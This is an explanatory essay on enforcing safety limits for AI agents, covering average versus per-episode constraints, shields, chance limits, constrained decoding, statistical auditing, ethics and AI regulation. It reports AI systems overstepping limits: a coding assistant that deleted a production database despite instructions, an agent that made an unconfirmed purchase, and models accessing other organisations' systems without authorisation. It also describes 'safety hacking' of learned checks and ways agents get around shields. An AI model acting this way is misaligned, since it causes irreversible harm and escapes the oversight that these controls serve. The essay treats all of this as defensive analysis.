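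McMahan and Zhu show that planning ahead is NP-hard in general, because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that complies is NP-hard. The office agent's single budget of 1 record is easy to plan for because it can take only two values. For finely graded costs, McMahan and Zhu offer faster approximations that can exceed the budget by a chosen margin. With a 5% margin, a stated limit of 100 allows up to 105.

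An auditor can test a running budget by starting episodes with most of it already used. Once the budget reaches 0 records, the office agent should refuse any action that could expose one, however much reward the action offers. The auditor should also check when the counter resets. If the software splits one request into five episodes, the agent gets a new budget in each and can expose five records without breaking its limit.

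### Recomputing the limit after each step

A ban based on the highest possible cost can be too strict for an agent that can't see its surroundings clearly. The cave rover could never enter a tunnel that had even a slight chance of being rocky, if rocks cost more than the limit. Ho and colleagues use expected costs instead, but apply the limit again after every observation. Ignoring discounting, the rule is:

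> new limit = old limit − expected cost of the action just taken

The rest of the plan must have an expected cost within the new limit, whatever the agent has observed so far.

Reading the sensor adds no cost, so the rover's limit is still 5 after a "rocky" reading. This rules out tunnel A, whose expected cost is 8. A late detour to tunnel B loses too much reward, so the best plan is now to commit to B from the start. The expected reward falls from 12 to 10, and the share of runs that break the recomputed limit falls from 51% to zero.

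The loss of reward varied widely in the other test problems. In one version of a task where a rover collects rock samples, the reward fell by 2%, from 11.98 to 11.77. In a larger version, it fell by 39%, from 10.78 to 6.61. Some of that loss may come from the search rather than the limit, since the planners had only five minutes and the new planner stores its plans less efficiently.

This method rules out the one-in-ten agent's random choice of mode, because once the draw selects fast mode, the expected number of exposed records is 10. Bad luck can still expose many records, though. Suppose an email contains ten records and the directory has a 10% chance of listing the wrong address. The expected number exposed is 1, so the agent may send the email under a limit of 1, and a tenth of such emails will expose ten records. Ho and colleagues accept this because they consider a limit on the worst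 outcome too conservative for agents that are unsure of their situation.

The method also reduces the limit by the expected number of exposed records, not the actual number. If the first email has a 10% chance of exposing five records, the method deducts 0.5 whether or not the leak happens. The agent could expose five records and still have half its allowance left.

The guarantee depends on the agent's probabilities being right, which an auditor can check against outcomes. Of the runs where the rover put the chance of rocks at 20%, about a fifth should be rocky. If half are, the expected cost of entering was 5, not 2.

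### Checking each action before it happens

A *shield* is a separate program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. The limit holds even if the agent is badly trained or trying to cause harm, as long as the shield works and the agent can't get around it. For the office agent, a mail gateway could count the customer records in each outgoing message, verify the recipient, and hold any message that might take the episode over its limit.

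The shield in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* turns a budget for the whole episode into a threshold for each action:

> threshold = remaining budget / remaining steps

The shield lets each action use at most an equal share of the remaining budget, so the total can't exceed the budget. It lowers this threshold further in heavy or rapidly changing traffic. If a proposed action would exceed the threshold, the shield substitutes a safer one.

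With a budget of one exposed record across ten emails, the threshold is 0.1 for the first email and reaches 1 only at the tenth. An email can't expose a fraction of a record, so the shield blocks every exposure before the tenth email. If only the third email is urgent, the shield stops the agent from exposing the record there, where it would help most, while a running budget would allow it.

In four driving simulations, this shield reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069, a fall of 92%. Two features of the design may explain the remaining collisions. The cost measures how close the car gets to other vehicles, so limiting it doesn't directly limit collisions. The guarantee also holds only if there is always an action below the threshold, which may not be true when the car has traffic on every side. The shield can then only choose the least risky action, which may still be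 over the threshold.

In all four simulations, the shielded cars also came closer to other vehicles or the edge of the track than the unshielded cars did. An auditor who measured only the smallest distance would have concluded that the shield made driving more dangerous.

Checking each action on its own can miss problems it leads to later. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), a robot estimates how likely each option is to let it finish the task within its remaining safety budget. The paper acknowledges that accurate estimates at each decision don't automatically provide a guarantee for the whole episode. Such a guarantee would require a bound on the estimation errors in every situation the robot could reach, and an argument connecting one decision to the next.

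An auditor can test a shield without running the agent by sending the shield forbidden actions. The auditor should also look for ways around the shield. For example, a gateway that checks email does not stop the agent from copying records to a shared folder. The log should show how often the shield intervened and how often its replacement action was itself over the threshold.

### Accepting a small probability

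If no method can rule out harm, the developer can set a chance limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how to obtain one from an ordinary limit on expected cost. For an episode of n steps and an acceptable probability of δ, they score each step as follows:

> unsafe step: 1 − δ/n
>
> safe step: −δ/n

The total for an episode is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is at most 0, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. By Markov's inequality, the probability of at least one unsafe step is then also at most δ.

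With ten emails and a δ of 1%, an unsafe email scores 0.999 and a safe one −0.001. Ten safe emails add up to only −0.01, so they can offset very little. Like other chance limits derived from an average, the rule is stricter than necessary when unsafe emails occur together, and it doesn't account for how many records each unsafe email exposes.

Mestres and colleagues found that training worked better when later costs counted for less, but this discounting loosens the bound, and they calculate by how much. For ten emails and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a nominal 1% becomes 1.05%. Their humanoid robot's episodes have 500 steps, and at that length the same factor would turn 1% into about 30%. An auditor needs both the discount factor and the episode length to work out the actual bound.

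They trained the humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid moving obstacles, then transferred the policies from simulation to real robots without further training. In the simulations, policies trained with their method broke the safety rules less often than those trained with a standard one, with similar rewards in most tasks. For squatting, a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task. Training directly on the probability of a safe episode tended to stall.

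The experiments don't meet all the theory's conditions. Mestres and colleagues say that they used fewer practice episodes per update than the theory requires, and that they have no tight bounds on the errors in their estimates. They also report that the robots were safer in practice than the theory guaranteed. An auditor should treat the 1% as a design target and measure the actual rate on a fresh sample.

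*A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works with any AI model, including chatbots. A classifier predicts whether an output is safe. The developer then uses examples labelled by people to estimate the probability that an output with a given classifier result is unsafe. The system chooses only outputs for which this probability is below the user's threshold. Because the labelled examples also influence training, the method makes its estimates deliberately pessimistic. In the experiments, it was up to 140 times safer than earlier methods at similar performance.

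The number of labelled examples limits how low the threshold can be set. By the rule of three, a threshold of 0.1% requires about 3,000 examples with no errors, and no finite number of examples can support a threshold of zero.

### "Almost surely safe" language models

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies a running budget to a language model as it writes, without retraining it. The system, InferenceGuard, generates several possible continuations of a response, keeps the best ones and repeats. A learned cost model scores harmfulness, and each response has a budget of 10. Continuations that use up the budget receive a large penalty. If the cost model can score only complete responses, a small network predicts whether a partial one will end within the budget.

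By their theorem, the best policy is safe "almost surely" if some policy can avoid an infinite penalty. In tests, every response stayed within the budget when the underlying model was Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. With Alpaca-7B, which had none, 91.04% did, which falls short of what the theorem guarantees for the best policy.

The theorem applies to an ideal policy, but the system can choose only from the continuations it generates. If all of them are harmful, it can't choose a safe one. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for choosing doesn't determine how many continuations are enough. They also haven't established whether the guarantee holds when someone deliberately tries to trick the model. The perfect score is limited evidence, because finding no failures in the test set's 3,400 responses is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.09%.

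A simpler approach, called *best-of-N*, generates N complete responses and picks the one with the highest score. It performed best among the methods Chittepu and colleagues compared that don't require retraining, although their limit applies to an average. Pandit and colleagues subtract a penalty from a response's score only if that response's cost exceeds the limit. When N was ten, over 90% of the chosen responses were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

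If failures were random, ten attempts should do much better than that. Even a model that gave a harmful answer 40% of the time would give ten in a row only once in about 10,000 prompts. The remaining failures probably come from prompts that the model nearly always answers badly or from errors in the scoring, and generating more responses won't fix either.

Ordinary sampling also makes probability 1 hard to achieve, because a language model gives every possible next word some probability, so every harmful text has some probability too. To make it zero, the developer has to remove words from the options. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) presents a method that guarantees outputs follow a rule, as long as a finite automaton can express it. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads text one symbol at a time and tracks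 which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a rule could restrict the office agent to a list of approved addresses, but it couldn't recognise every way of describing a customer's medical history. The paper also warns that a correctly formatted command can still be malicious.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk, limits how much more likely a model is to produce any text than a safer reference model. It compares the two models' probabilities for each word. Each word uses up part of a budget K, and any unused budget carries over to later words. No text can then be more than eᴷ times as likely as it is under the reference model. If K is 6.9, this factor is about 1,000, so a passage with a one in a trillion chance under the reference model has at most a one in a billion chance. The bound holds for every text and not just on average, but it keeps copying rare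 only if the reference model rarely copies, which the auditor has to test separately.

### When the guarantee fails

In a noisy environment, there may be no policy that keeps every episode within the limit. Suppose that even in careful mode, the office agent sends ten records to the wrong person in one episode out of 10,000 because the directory is out of date. Then no policy that sends such files can keep an episode within the 1-record limit with probability 1. McMahan and Zhu's algorithm would report that the problem has no solution. Training with a finite penalty would still produce a policy, so having a trained agent doesn't prove that the limit is achievable.

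The company could make the limit achievable by letting the agent send at most one record per episode. That would also stop it from sending customer lists to the people who need them.

The usual method, which applies the same penalty to every record, can fail even when a good policy exists. With a limit of 1 record in every episode, steady mode is the best policy, but no per-record penalty selects it. Penalizing only the records above the limit works better. With a penalty of λ for each excess record, careful mode scores 6, steady mode 6.3 and fast mode 10 − 9λ, so steady mode is best once λ is above about 0.41. RePO applies a similar idea to language model responses.

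In larger problems, one penalty weight may not suit every situation. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain that a single weight tends to make an agent too cautious in safe situations and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. A separate weight for each situation avoids this, but there may be infinitely many situations, so a neural network has to predict the weights. Standard training then swings between too little caution and too much, partly because correcting the weight for one situation also changes the weights for similar ones. Zhang and colleagues reduce these swings by adding a penalty on the square of the violation and training the network in a more stable way. They prove that the weights converge under standard assumptions.

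Small changes to an every-episode limit can have large effects. Lowering the limit from 1 record to 0.99 rules out steady mode and reduces the best reward from 6.3 to 6. Under an average limit, the same change reduces it only from 6.4 to 6.396. McMahan and Zhu point out that linear programming and other methods that rely on gradual change do not work when there are such jumps.

All of these methods also limit the cost only as the system measures it. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for an output that passes a learned safety check but breaks the real rule. Choosing the best of many outputs can make this more likely. If 1% of an agent's outputs are unsafe but wrongly accepted by the check, a set of 100 contains at least one such output 63% of the time. The system picks the accepted output with the highest reward, and careless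 work often earns more. An auditor should therefore have a different judge grade the outputs the system chose, since the original check has already approved them.

### What the guarantee costs

In the office example, replacing the average limit with an every-episode limit lowers the highest expected reward the agent can get. The table shows this maximum under each kind of limit, when the agent chooses one mode for a whole episode.

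| Limit, in records | Average limit | Every-episode limit, with steady mode | Every-episode limit, without steady mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At a limit of 1 record, the guarantee reduces the reward by 0.1 points, or 1.6%, if steady mode exists. Without steady mode, the agent has to work carefully in every episode, and the reduction is 0.4 points, or about 6%. At a limit of 9, the guarantee reduces the reward by more than a third, because fast mode slightly exceeds the limit and every other mode stays far below it. A developer can often reduce the loss by adding an intermediate mode, such as one that skips only the checks on familiar recipients.

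If a reward point is worth €10, the guarantee costs €1 per episode with steady mode and €4 without it, or €10,000 and €40,000 over 10,000 episodes. With steady mode, about 1,000 leaks of ten records become 10,000 leaks of one, so the total number of exposed records stays at about 10,000. Without steady mode, the guarantee prevents all of these leaks, at €4 per record.

Sometimes the guarantee reduces reward only slightly or not at all. The agent that handles exactly one email in ten fast loses no reward, and the agent that exposes a customer list in one episode in a thousand loses very little. If each exposure earns it 1 extra point, forbidding exposures lowers its average reward by 0.001 points per episode.

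Lowering the average limit still allows large leaks, and it can reduce reward more than enforcing a limit in every episode. With an average limit of 0.5 records, the best policy still leaks ten records at a time, in 5% of episodes. Its reward is 6.2, which is less than the steady agent gets without ever exceeding 1 record.

These figures assume that enforcement has no overhead and makes no mistakes. If a mail gateway wrongly stopped 2% of the steady agent's episodes, and each of those earned no points, the average loss from false alarms would be about 0.13 points per episode, which is more than the loss from the guarantee.

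## When an every-episode guarantee should be required

People who agree on how an agent behaves can still disagree about how strictly it should have to meet a safety limit. Some would require the limit to hold only on average, some would require it to hold in every episode, and others would decide based on the harm involved.

### Three positions

The argument for average limits is based on the total number of records exposed. Over 10,000 episodes, the steady agent costs the company €10,000 more than the one-in-ten agent and exposes the same number of records. If correcting the address directory would prevent exposures at €1 each, the company could have prevented 10,000 exposures by spending that money on corrections instead.

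Whether work meets an every-episode limit also depends on how the company divides it into episodes, even though the total harm stays the same. Nobody demands a guarantee for each case from surgeons or bus companies, because they could meet it only by stopping work.

Supporters of an every-episode rule reply that safe episodes for other customers don't help a customer whose records leaked. Some harm is permanent, so later good behaviour can't make up for it. An attacker who can choose the episode will choose one in which the agent behaves unsafely. Violations of an every-episode rule are also easier to prove, because a single transcript can be enough, while estimating an average may take 15,400 transcripts. Customers can therefore help to enforce the rule.

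The tiered position limits the average amount of small harms that add up, limits the chance of serious ones, and prohibits the worst, with the prohibition enforced outside the model. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of approach to the US government. It cites IEC 61508, an industrial standard that ties the permitted probability of failure to the consequences. An emergency system that rarely has to act may fail up to once in every 10 times it is needed at the standard's lowest level, but less than once in 10,000 at the highest.

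Sorting harms into tiers avoids requiring guarantees that achieve little, but a developer who does the sorting has a motive to put harms in low tiers. Small harms can also accumulate. An agent that exposes one record in each of a thousand episodes stays in the mildest tier, even if all the records belong to the same person.

### Whether harms add up and whether anyone can undo them

If leaking many records at once is worse than leaking the same number one at a time, a supporter of averages can keep the average limit and redefine the cost, for example as the square of the number of records leaked in an episode. The steady agent then has an average cost of 1, the one-in-ten agent 10, and the one-in-a-thousand agent 1,000. An average limit on this cost would distinguish all three.

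A limit on average harm works as long as the developer can sensibly quantify the worst harm. It fails for a harm that ends the activity, because no later episodes remain to offset it. If each episode has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the company, the chance of surviving 10,000 episodes is about 0.005%. An average across many hypothetical companies would not show this risk to the owner of a single company.

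Rabanser and colleagues mention two incidents that differ in how easily someone could repair the damage. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation, but a shop can refund a purchase. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and a deleted database can be restored only if there is a copy.

Whether an action can be reversed therefore depends partly on how the system is designed. Princeton University's response calls rollback and undo mechanisms especially important when no person reviews an agent's work before it takes effect. A company with tested backups can repair in a few hours what might otherwise have been a catastrophe, and an average limit on those hours may be enough. No comparable mechanism can undo the exposure of personal data. Once a stranger has read a patient's medical file, money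 may compensate the patient but doesn't restore their privacy.

### Whether a fair chance justifies a foreseen victim

An average limit often makes it certain that somebody will suffer without determining who. Philosophers have examined this situation most closely within *contractualism*, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it is justifiable to each person it affects. Contractualists compare individual complaints instead of adding them together, so they would save one person from death even if that left any number of others with mild headaches. They disagree about how to count a complaint when harm is only possible.

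Frick (2015) defends an *ex ante* view in *Contractualism and social risk*, where the strength of each person's complaint depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. A one-in-a-thousand risk of death then gives a person a thousandth of the complaint that certain death would. On the *ex post* view, complaints depend on the outcome expected in advance, and whoever ends up as the victim has a full complaint.

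Frick's main example concerns a million children with a deadly virus and three possible vaccines:

| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, with one leg paralysed |
| 2 | Each child has a separate 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise stays healthy |
| 3 | 1,000 children, whose names are known, die, and the rest stay healthy |

On the ex ante view, vaccine 2 is better than vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 is better than vaccine 3. Rüger (2018) explains the reasoning for a single child in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. If a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 and vaccine 1 has 8, so every parent would choose vaccine 2. On the ex post view, vaccine 1 is the right choice, because some child will almost certainly die under vaccine 2, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg.

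The coin agent resembles vaccine 2 because it leaks at random. An agent that always exposes customers whose account numbers end in 7 resembles vaccine 3 once the operator knows about the pattern. Both agents may leak an average of one record per episode, but Frick's argument justifies only the coin agent.

Rüger objects that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose tests show that vaccine 3 will fail for exactly 1,000 children, but the laboratory loses their names. The vaccine will still fail for the same children, but each child's risk now looks like 0.1%, so the ex ante view permits it. By the same reasoning, an operator could improve its moral position by not checking which customers its agent harms. Frick would accept ignorance as an excuse only if finding out would take an unjustifiable amount of effort. Since an operator can easily break down its logs by customer,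 it could rarely use this excuse.

In a harsher example from Rüger, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let the villain either kill the one hostage behind ordinary glass or permanently disfigure the 25 behind thick glass, which lowers each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is behind the ordinary glass, under contractualism you should save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if you sacrifice the unknown person and 9.52 if you don't. On the ex ante view, you may then let that person die to spare the others a much smaller harm. Rüger thinks contractualism was supposed to rule out this kind of trade.

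Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes that the strength of a person's complaint depends on whether the facts already determine the victim, even if nobody can name them. Suppose a government must choose between an option that costs one man a leg and an option that kills one of 40 million Californians. If a gene determines which Californian will die, that person has a full complaint because their death is certain. But if a truly random wheel will pick the victim, nobody faces more than a tiny risk, and Steuwer permits the second option. Michael Otsuka, who devised the comparison, would save the Californian in both cases.

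On Steuwer's view, a customer whose kind of request always triggers a leak has a full complaint even before anyone discovers the trigger. The coin agent is harder to judge, because a seed that exists before the company deploys the agent arguably already determines which episodes will leak. Those episodes would still be undetermined at deployment if they depended on a later public dice roll instead.

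Steuwer also compares ways of spreading the same risk. With the wheel, exactly one Californian dies. With a separate random gun aimed at each person, there is a 63% chance that at least one dies. With a gas that has a one in 40 million chance of turning toxic, either everyone dies or nobody does. All three have an expected toll of one death, so an average limit treats them alike. An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints by how unlikely the harm is can't treat them alike. With the gas, even the unluckiest person has only a tiny chance of dying, so this contractualist would have to permit it while perhaps forbidding the wheel.

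Few regulators would worry less about the gas, so contractualism is a poor guide to rare harms that affect many people at once. Ossenkopp (2026) raises a related objection to the ex ante view in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*. Francis rejects the most popular versions of both views and argues that it is sometimes better to prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people than to save a few from certain harm of the same kind.

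The parents in the vaccine case accept the gamble because each child stands to gain from it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers people who don't gain. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to debris from an aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths with the same one-in-a-million risk, so about ten such victims were foreseeable. The ex post view seems to ban air travel, which is hard to accept. The ex ante view permits it, but Endörfer argues that it can't explain why Jeb deserves compensation for the lost arm (say, €1 million) instead of for the tiny risk of losing it (€1).

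Endörfer concludes that the ex post view handles compensation better and is less prohibitive than critics suppose. Whichever view is right, a fair chance alone is a weak justification to the people in a company's files, because they are often in Jeb's position. The operator has a much stronger case if it also took reasonable care and has set money aside for the victims it expects.

### When someone can steer the agent

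Arguments from a fair chance assume that nobody deliberately causes the harmful episodes. In the earlier red-teaming example, export requests added 0.6 records to the average in ordinary use, but someone who made them on purpose obtained 300 records per episode. When an outsider can seek out a harm, the limit therefore has to hold in the worst situation the outsider can create, not just on average over ordinary requests.

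An every-episode limit isn't enough either if the outsider can start many episodes. If the limit is one record per episode, an outsider who succeeds a thousand times gets a thousand records. The company also needs a limit on total records for each user, recipient or day.

Such limits are easier to trust outside the model, where a persuasive message can't change them. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) argues that one check can't be enough, because the information needed arrives at different times. Its example is a care robot told to visit three rooms. Before the robot observes anything, one layer compares the plan with the instructions and the care home's rules. A second uses sensors to check whether conditions allow the plan, and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. A third supervises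 the robot's movements.

The second layer gives a definite yes or no each time, but a sensor can be wrong, so its guarantee across many cases is still a probability. If each layer works 99% of the time when the previous one has worked, all three work about 97% of the time. A prohibition enforced outside the model is as certain as the facts it relies on. Withholding permission to delete files relies on very few facts, while checking that an email has the right recipient relies on many.

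### What a test can certify case by case

*Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, seems to offer guarantees for individual cases without assumptions about how an agent works. For each new request, it could give an upper bound on how many records the episode will expose. To get a bound that is right at least 99% of the time, an auditor could take 999 past episodes, sort them from fewest to most exposed records, and use the 990th value. This requires only that past and new episodes come from the same distribution, in no particular order.

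The 99% guarantee holds on average over requests. Suppose the one-in-a-thousand agent leaks on every export request and no others. Among 999 past episodes, about one contains a leak, so the 990th smallest value is 0. The bound of zero leaked records is right for 99.9% of requests but wrong for every export request.

A stronger guarantee would hold at 99% for each individual situation. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can provide this for every possible distribution. *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, 2021) sets out the result. If exact situations practically never recur, a method with this guarantee must give a bound as high as the largest possible leak at least 99% of the time in almost every situation. This is because past episodes can't rule out a small set of situations in which the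 agent exposes everything, and the new request might be one of them.

Slightly weakening the requirement barely helps. Suppose the bound must be right 99% of the time within every possible group that makes up at least 0.1% of requests. An auditor can meet this requirement with a bound that is right 99.999% of the time overall, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 1% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. The standard method needs at least 99,999 past episodes to produce such a bound.

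Leaks are far easier to bound for groups of episodes that the auditor names beforehand. With 99 past export requests, the largest leak among them is a valid 99% upper bound on the leak from the next one. For this agent, that bound would be 1,000 records. This is the warning the buyer needs, but the auditor can give it only after thinking to name export requests as a group.

These theorems apply to methods that learn only from examples, with no other assumptions. An auditor could do better by assuming that similar requests lead to similar behaviour, but this is risky for language models because slight rewording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. If a database is designed never to release more than 50 records, that limit holds without any such assumption. When a buyer needs a guarantee for every case, the system's design has to provide it, and testing can then check that the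 design works.

### Car emissions and aircraft failures

The EU limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, so a heavy emitter can stay on sale if cleaner cars offset it. But its Euro 6 standard limits the nitrogen oxides from each car, to 60 milligrams per kilometre for petrol and 80 for diesel. Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a car emits it, so only the total matters. Nitrogen oxides harm people near the road, who don't benefit from a clean car in another city.

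The US Environmental Protection Agency's Tier 3 rules of 2014 limited smog-forming gases both for each car model and on average across a manufacturer's sales. Manufacturers had to certify each model at one of seven levels, from 0 to 160 milligrams per mile, and bring their sales average down to 30 by 2025. A manufacturer could offset cars at 160 by selling electric ones, but under the 2025 average, cars at 160 could make up at most 18.75% of its sales, even if all its other cars were electric. It could not sell a model at 200, however many electric cars it sold.

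Aviation has one of the strictest safety targets of any industry, but the target is a rate. Rabanser and colleagues cite the Federal Aviation Administration's figure of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. According to the agency's guidance, there was historically about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate, which is one per billion hours.

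The billion-hour figure averages over all flights of an aircraft type. US regulations therefore add rules that a low average risk can't satisfy. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Since 2024, the regulations have also limited the risk on flights where one part has already failed without anyone noticing. Such flights may be so rare that they hardly affect the average, but their passengers face a much higher risk than average. Similarly, the cave rover faces a higher risk than its average after its sensor reads "rocky".

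Nobody could confirm the target by testing alone, because by the rule of three that would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts and from backups that fail independently. No comparable calculation exists for a language model, whose errors don't come from separate parts with known failure rates. Princeton University's response suggests that agents working alone in critical areas will need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. In March 2026, it judged that no agent came close. Demonstrating a 99.999% success rate by testing would take about 300,000 episodes without a failure.

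### What current AI rules ask auditors to check

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that creates no new regulatory requirements. Under its four layers, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees the other three layers (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

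"Working" could mean that a control keeps harm low on average or that it stops every case, and the four layers don't specify which. One of the accord's commitments, that companies should ensure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, sounds absolute. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had already reported four cases of its Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation. One such case would breach the commitment if it applies to every episode, but if it limits only the rate, an auditor would need to know the number of runs and the permitted rate. The auditor should settle which reading applies before starting work.

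The timetable makes this harder. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them.

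*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes "AI Assurance Levels" to standardise what conclusions different audits can support. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A reader could use an audit's level to judge how far to trust its conclusion, but would still need to know whether that conclusion is about an average across episodes.

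Whether an audit can stop a deployment also matters, because an auditor who can only report may be too late to prevent irreversible harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two companies' proposals for American law. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator couldn't block a model's deployment, while Anthropic proposed tests like those in aviation, after which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed.

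The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* presents the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice as one way to comply. Under that chapter, providers define their own criteria for acceptable risk, and there is no common figure. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act calls for tests against "probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. That wording permits both limits on the average and limits on the chance of a violation, and it lets the provider choose the number.

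### Spending, disclosure and deletion

The tiered position fits these considerations best, provided the company sorts each action by the worst result someone could make it produce rather than by its usual result. The table applies this position to three things an office agent might do.

| | Spending company money | Disclosing personal data | Deleting data irreversibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do harms add up? | Yes, up to what the company can afford | Partly, as a long list attracts thieves | No, as losing the last copy may end the business |
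| Can anyone repair them? | Often, with a refund | Money can compensate but not restore secrecy | No |
| Who bears them? | Mainly the company | People in the files | The company and its customers |
| Can outsiders steer the agent? | Yes, with false invoices | Yes, with requests for lists | Yes, with instructions hidden in a document |
| Can an auditor verify a strict limit? | Yes, on the amount | On the size of a leak, but not on every recipient | Yes, by checking permissions |
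| Rule to require | Average limit, plus caps on spending | Chance limit, plus a cap on records | Prohibition outside the model |

For spending, the company might accept an average of €2 in mistaken payments per episode, or €20,000 over 10,000 episodes. A payment card that refuses more than €200 per episode and €1,000 per day limits the loss from false invoices. The daily cap is essential because without it, someone who sent a hundred false invoices could collect €20,000 in an afternoon.

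A limit of zero on wrongful disclosures of personal data would stop the agent from doing its job, since it has to send records to people who need them and an address may be wrong. A reasonable rule would allow a wrongful disclosure in at most one episode in a thousand, with a gateway that blocks further messages once an episode has released 50 records. These two limits keep the average at or below 0.05 wrongly disclosed records per episode. An auditor could support the one-in-a-thousand limit with 2,995 clean transcripts and test the gateway directly. Lists of more than 50 records should need a person's approval, and a separate cap for each recipient should prevent anyone from collecting a list 50 records at a time.

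For deletion, the agent's account should lack permission to erase anything permanently. It could move files to a holding area for 30 days, after which a person decides whether to erase them. The auditor can read the list of permissions and have the agent's account try to erase a test file, without estimating the probability of a rare event. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not a substitute, as the Replit incident shows. Held files take up space, and customers may have a legal right to prompt erasure. A company that wants to avoid the delay could let the agent delete files that have tested backups and limit the average time spent restoring them, as long as the agent has no access to the backups.
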